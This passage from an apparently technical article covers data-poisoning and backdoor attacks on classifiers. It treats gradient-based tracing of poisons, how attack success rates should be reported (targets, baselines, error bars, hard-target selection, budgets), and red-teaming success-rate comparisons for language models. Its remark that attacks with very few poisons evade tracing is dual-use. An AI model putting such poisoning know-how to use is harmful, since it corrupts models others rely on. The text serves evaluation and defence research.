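\mathrm{GAS}_i=\sum_t\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\frac{\langle g_{i,t},\,g_{\mathrm{test},t}\rangle}{\|g_{i,t}\|\,\|g_{\mathrm{test},t}\|}
$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size at point $t$ in training, and $b$ is the number of examples in each step. The gradient $g_{i,t}$ is computed on the training example, and $g_{\mathrm{test},t}$ on the test example with the label that the final model gives it. Dividing by the gradients' lengths matters because networks often learn poisons quickly and with high confidence, which makes the poisons' gradients small. Older influence estimates therefore tended to miss the poisons.

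The defender then scores each training example's influence by how far it lies above the median, relative to the typical spread, and ranks the test examples by their $\kappa$-th largest score. If that score is high, at least $\kappa$ training examples have exceptional influence on the test example. To undo a suspected attack, the defender removes the most influential training examples and retrains, repeating until the target's predicted label changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this is bound to succeed for any target the defender has identified. But if the suspect was never a target, the procedure could delete good data until a correct prediction becomes wrong, so a person should check the suspect first.

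They tested the method on two backdoor attacks and two single-target attacks. One of the single-target attacks used 50 poisons among more than 67,000 film-review phrases to change how a language model judged a chosen phrase. Given the target, the method found the poisons almost perfectly. The other, convex polytope, used 50 poisons among 25,000 images, and the method found most of them.

The four attacks did not include gradient matching, which may be harder to trace because each of 500 poisons might align only weakly with the target's gradient. The tracing method also applies only to attacks that succeeded, and only if the defender includes the target among the examples they check.

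*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compares several influence estimates on backdoor data and shows how much the choice matters. Removing training examples at random caught 10.5% of the poisons. TRAK, an established gradient-based method, caught between 9.5% and 20%, depending on which model output it was used to explain, and the backdoor still worked about 80% of the time after retraining. A simpler method, comparing the model's internal features, caught 49% on average and lowered the backdoor's success rate to 57%, but its results varied very widely.

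*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) includes a test on a much simpler attack, in which the attacker adds a mislabelled copy of a randomly chosen test example. A single exact copy should be far easier to trace than hundreds of slightly altered, correctly labelled images.

Tracing may also work worst for the easiest targets. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that attacks with fewer than $\kappa$ poisons are much harder to detect. Easy targets need the fewest poisons, and one was often enough in Koh and Liang's dog-or-fish experiment. An attacker who can choose the target could pick an easy one and leave very few poisons for this method to find.

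## How should the strength of an attack be reported?

An average success rate means little unless readers know which targets it covers and how much those targets differ. Researchers usually have this information already, so publishing it takes little extra work. But some choices bias the results if researchers make them after seeing the data, so the order of the steps matters.

### Define success and the targets in advance

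Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined success rates in AI red teaming, where testers try to make a language model produce harmful answers. They argue that comparing two rates makes sense only if both estimate comparable quantities. In one of their examples, a paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. But the new attack got 392 answers to each harmful request and counted the most promising one, while the older attack got only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

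A poisoning attack can score higher if it gets several attempts and only the best one counts. In the three-group approximation of the plane results, the average attack success rate (ASR) is 79%. If a pair counted as a success whenever at least one of eight trials succeeded, the same attack would score 97%. Picking the best of several poison classes, or of several sets of poisons, would also raise the score. Experimenters should therefore state what counts as one success and how many attempts the attacker gets.

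For models that generate text or images, readers also need the error rates of the method used to judge whether an output counts as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time. An automatic judge with 80% accuracy on each could still score one at 46% and the other at 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

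A report should state which test set and classes the targets came from, whether they were drawn at random, and any exclusions. It should list the numbers of images, poison classes per image and trials per image-class pair separately, because 800 trials could mean 800 pairs tested once or ten pairs tested 80 times. Geiping and colleagues published the identity of each target image so that others can repeat their experiments exactly. They also encouraged later researchers to draw new pairs, ideally more of them, so that attacks don't become tuned to the same ten pairs.

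Papers should report the poison budget as a count as well as a percentage. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% and changed the size of the training set, success rates followed no consistent trend, and whether feature collision or convex polytope was more successful depended on the size. So a 1% budget on one dataset isn't comparable with 1% on another. Papers should also state whether the poisons replace clean images or are added to them. Xu and colleagues note that replacement is easier for the attacker because it also removes clean data.

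### Check the same pairs on clean models

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a success rate is evidence for a hypothesis only when compared with the rate expected under the alternative. If a test gets harmful answers 90% of the time from both safe and unsafe models, its result does not help distinguish them.

The baseline for a poisoning attack is a model trained on clean data. An experimenter can train 20 clean models and check every pair of test example and attacker's label on each of them, and the same 20 models can be used for any number of pairs. The experimenter can then publish both the attack success rate (ASR) and the rate at which clean models already predict the attacker's label, instead of dropping the affected pairs.

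### Show the distribution and say what the error bar covers

When each pair has only a few trials, the simplest way to show the distribution is to report how many pairs had each number of successes. Quantiles, such as the median and the tenth percentile, make it easier to compare experiments with different numbers of trials. Chouldechova and colleagues found a case where the average would have hidden a real change. As they raised the temperature, which makes a language model's answers more random, the average success rate per answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But success became less likely for many prompts, while others went from almost never succeeding to succeeding occasionally.

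In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend stating whether a score describes a fixed set of test items or the wider population they came from, since the two need different error bars. They also recommend mixed models, which separate differences between items from inconsistency on the same item. In announcing the report, NIST described two sets of questions on which language models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question, but more between questions, than on questions about logical fallacies.

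For poisoning, a mixed model could take this form:

$$
\log\frac{p_{iy}}{1-p_{iy}}=\mu+a_i+b_y+c_{iy}
$$

Here $p_{iy}$ is the true success rate for image $i$ and poison class $y$, and $\mu$ sets the overall level. The other terms describe how easy the image is in general ($a_i$), how easy the poison class is in general ($b_y$), and how well the two match ($c_{iy}$). Fitting this model to the 900 plane pairs would show whether the hard pairs belong to a few resistant planes. However, such models usually assume that the effects follow a bell curve, which may fit badly when more than half of the pairs succeed every time.

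The standard error should also account for clusters. If an experimenter attacks each image with several poison classes, the attacks on each image form a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that this adjustment tripled the standard error on one set of reading questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas for error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, tend to give error bars that are much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. They recommend Bayesian intervals and other alternatives. In Geiping and colleagues' test without random crops and flips, for example, the attack succeeded in every trial on all ten pairs, so the usual formula gives a success rate of 100% with a standard error of zero. Yet if 26% of all pairs were resistant, a random draw of ten would still include no resistant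 pairs about 5% of the time.

According to the conference checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which source of variation an error bar covers and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. Poisoning papers use both. The figure after ± is a standard error in Geiping and colleagues' tables but a standard deviation in Xu and colleagues' table of poison classes. The average in Xu and colleagues' "60% ± 42" for birds is more precise than it looks, because with nearly 100 pairs the standard error is only about 4 or 5 points. Authors should also avoid symmetrical bars that extend beyond the possible range, according to the checklist. For example, 86.25% plus two standard errors of 9.43 points would exceed 100%.

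### Compare attacks on the same pairs

When comparing two attacks, the experimenter should use the same targets, poison classes and images to alter for both. Here is an invented comparison with six pairs and eight trials each. The experimenter assigned the pairs to difficulty groups beforehand, using other data.

| Pair | Difficulty group | Attack A | Attack B | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
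| 1 | Easy | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | +25 |
| 2 | Easy | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | +25 |
| 3 | Middle | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | +37.5 |
| 4 | Middle | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | +37.5 |
| 5 | Hard | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | −37.5 |
| 6 | Hard | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | −37.5 |
| **All six** | | **68.8%** | **60.4%** | **+8.3** |
| **Hardest third** | | **6.3%** | **43.8%** | **−37.5** |

Attack A has the higher average success rate, so an attacker who can choose among several targets would prefer it. But attack B is far better against the hardest third of targets, and an attacker who has to hit one of those would prefer B.

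Testing both attacks on the same pairs also makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the 8.3-point difference is 15 points when calculated from the last column, and would be 21 points if the attacks had been tested on different pairs with the same spread of results. Six pairs are too few to show which attack has the better average in either case.

Xu and colleagues' TinyImageNet results may contain a real example. For one poison class, gradient matching beat bullseye polytope 78% to 59% on high-EPA images but lost 53% to 75% on low-EPA images. With four images per group, the reversal could easily be chance.

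*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for how many items such a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is

$$
n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/k+\sigma_B^2/k}{d^2}
$$

where $k$ is the number of trials per pair, $\omega^2$ is the variance across pairs of the true difference between the attacks, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the attacks' average within-target variances. Suppose both attacks vary as much as in the approximated plane results, and their true success rates have a correlation of 0.5. With eight trials per pair, detecting a 10-point difference takes 85 pairs, and a 5-point difference takes about 340. If each attack had its own random pairs, a 10-point difference would take 154 pairs per attack. With only ten shared pairs, the true difference would have to be about 29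 points.

### Hard targets chosen by EPA

Xu and colleagues propose reporting the ASR on the highest-EPA images, which has advantages over picking hard targets from attack results. The experimenter can choose the images before attacking anything, and the choice is the same for every attack, so it can't be adjusted to suit one of them. If someone published the EPA of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for a standard network, everyone could use the same hard group without having to compute EPA themselves.

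Until then, ranking the images by EPA takes 100 clean training runs. That is far fewer than the 7,200 runs in the plane experiment, but more than the 80 in a typical experiment by Geiping and colleagues. If a clean run takes as long as the slowest poisoned runs, 100 of them would take 167 hours on CIFAR-10 and over 300 on TinyImageNet. Fewer runs might give nearly the same ranking, which would be easy to check.

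A bigger problem is that EPA barely predicts gradient matching's success on random planes, and failed in the latest TinyImageNet test. Even on CIFAR-10, the planes with the highest EPA aren't the hardest group to attack. The top 5% by EPA had an average ASR of 47%, while 17% of the pairs in the ordinary sample of planes had an ASR below 40%.

The result also depends on which EPA cut-off the experimenter chooses. On VGG-13, gradient matching had trouble only with the highest-EPA images, so the success rate for the top 5% could be much lower than for the top 30%. Experimenters should therefore fix the cut-off in advance.

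High-EPA targets are a useful test alongside a random sample. Experimenters should label the result "top 5% by EPA" rather than "worst case", because some targets outside that group are almost certainly harder to attack.

### Hard targets chosen by their results

The obvious alternative is to attack a random sample and call the pairs with the lowest observed ASR the hardest. This makes them look harder than they are. Suppose every pair has a true success rate of 80%, so that no pair is harder than any other. After eight trials each, the results would look like this:

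| Successes out of 8 | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| 8 | 16.8% |
| 7 | 33.6% |
| 6 | 29.4% |
| 5 | 14.7% |
| 4 or fewer | 5.6% |

The worst tenth would be all the pairs with four or fewer successes and some of those with five. Their observed ASR would average 54% purely by bad luck, and they would average 80% in new trials. With four trials per pair, the worst tenth's observed ASR would be 43%.

The remedy is to choose the hardest pairs using one set of trials and measure their success rate on another. With eight trials per pair, the experimenter can choose using the first four and measure on the last four, then swap the halves and average the results. If every pair had a true rate of 80%, this would give 80% on average.

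The bias is smaller when pairs differ, but it doesn't disappear. Among the approximated planes, the worst tenth after eight trials would appear to succeed 10% of the time, although their true rate is about 20%. The split method would give about 24%. This estimate is unbiased for the pairs the method selects, but selecting the hardest pairs from four trials is less reliable than from eight, so the selection includes a few easier ones.

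*DepthBenchCAD* (2026), a paper on evaluating computer-aided design programs, cites a similar bias. Researchers who use the same tests to pick a model and to estimate its error tend to underestimate that error.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared ways to use the trials reserved for choosing, in the case of training prompts that researchers label as hard because a language model rarely solves them. One estimate from 128 answers identified the hard prompts more consistently than four estimates from 32 answers each, where a prompt counted as hard only if all four agreed. Experimenters should therefore pool all the trials they use for choosing into one estimate per pair.

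### Measure success at several budgets

A single budget can hide differences in difficulty, as the dog images in Xu and colleagues' experiment showed. Results at several budgets also show roughly how many poisons each group needs. By linear interpolation between the measured budgets, the high-EPA dogs reached 50% success at a budget of about 0.21%, or 105 altered images. The low-EPA dogs had already passed 50% at the smallest budget tested, 50 images. The high-EPA dogs therefore needed at least about twice as many poisons to reach 50%.

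Lower budgets will often be more informative than higher ones. When Geiping and colleagues raised the budget for single targets from 1% to 4% and then 6%, the success rate went from 90% to 95% and back to 90%.

Running every pair at every budget would take too much computing. Researchers can instead pick a few pairs that were easy in the main experiment and a few that were hard, then run new trials on them at each budget. The standard budget needs new trials too, because the original ones were used to choose the pairs.

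### More targets or more trials?

Suppose making one set of poisons costs as much as $c$ training runs. Testing $n$ pairs with $k$ trials each then costs $n(c+k)$ runs. For a fixed total, the standard error of the average is smallest when

$$
k=\sqrt{c\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}{\operatorname{Var}(p)}}
$$

The ratio of within-target to between-target variation is about 0.88 for the approximated planes. Extra trials are more useful when poisons take a lot of compute to make or when chance strongly affects the outcome.

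For gradient matching on CIFAR-10, $c$ is probably around 1. Eight restarts of 250 steps on 500 images process a million images in total, as many as 20 epochs of training. Each one takes more computation than in ordinary training, because the attack has to differentiate a gradient, and the victim trains for 40 epochs. With $c=1$, the equivalent of 800 training runs could buy any of these designs:

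| Trials per pair | Pairs | Standard error of the average | Standard error for one pair with a true rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.0 points | 50 points |
| 2 | 267 | 2.2 points | 35 points |
| 4 | 160 | 2.6 points | 25 points |
| 8 | 89 | 3.3 points | 18 points |
| 16 | 47 | 4.5 points | 12.5 points |

For a given amount of compute, one trial per pair gives the most precise average. A second trial is needed to measure how much the pairs differ, and it barely affects that precision. Four trials are a reasonable compromise for an experiment that also reports the hardest third of pairs. Even in a small experiment, switching from ten pairs with eight trials each to 30 pairs with two trials each would cut the standard error from 9.9 points to 6.5 for about the same compute.

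Running several trials per pair makes more sense for an attack like MetaPoison, where making the poisons for one pair takes about as much compute as 222 training runs. With compute equal to 20,000 runs, going from one trial per pair to eight would reduce the number of pairs only from 90 to 87, and the standard error would fall from 4.3 points to 3.4. The standard error would be lowest at about 14 trials per pair.

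*The Implementation Lottery* (2026) examines a similar choice for AI-written research programs. Producing and judging a new program took 2.6 times as long as running an existing one with another seed in one setting, and 3.7 times as long in the other. A second seed would have been worthwhile only if these ratios had exceeded 13.0 and 9.5, respectively. The corresponding threshold for the approximated planes is about 2.3.

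All these calculations need estimates of the two kinds of variation, which usually come from a small pilot experiment. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), which studies how to divide a budget between questions and repeated runs of a search agent, cites earlier work showing that such plans are sensitive to the sample they are based on. A pilot with ten pairs might include no hard pairs and lead researchers to plan for far too few targets.

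### A sample report

All the data in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack and victim | Gradient matching against ResNet-18, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs |
| Attacker's limits | 500 of 50,000 training images altered (1%, or a tenth of the poison class), perturbation bound of 8, correct labels |
| Definition of success | The target receives the poison class at the end of one training run |
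| Targets | 100 test images, drawn at random from all ten classes, with no exclusions |
| Poison classes | 2 per image, drawn at random, giving 200 pairs |
| Trials | 4 per pair, all on the same set of poisons, 800 in total |
| Clean models | 20 models gave the poison class in 28 of 4,000 checks (0.7%) |
| Successes per pair | 4 of 4: 104 pairs; 3 of 4: 38; 2 of 4: 20; 1 of 4: 16; 0 of 4: 22 |
| Quantiles of ASR per pair | Tenth percentile 0%, lower quartile 50%, median 100% |
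| Average ASR | 73.3%, with a standard error of 3.0 points over the 100 images (95% interval 67% to 79%) |
| Variance due to differences between pairs | 49% |
| Hardest third of pairs | 43%, chosen on two trials and measured on the other two, then the reverse |
| Attack B on the same pairs | Average 6 points lower (standard error 2.4); hardest third 4 points higher (standard error 5) |
| Computing, without attack B | 1,380 training runs, including 20 clean ones, and 300 sets of poisons |

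For the budget test, the experimenter drew 20 pairs from the 104 that always succeeded and 20 from the 22 that never did, and ran four new trials on each pair at each budget:

| Poison budget | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% | – |
| 0.25% | 79% | – |
| 0.5% | 91% | 6% |
| 1% | 96% | 14% |
| 2% | – | 21% |

At the original 1% budget, the pairs that had never succeeded now succeed 14% of the time, and those that had always succeeded fail 4% of the time. If the experimenter had defined the hardest third as the 67 pairs with the lowest observed success rates, its ASR would have been 31% instead of 43%.
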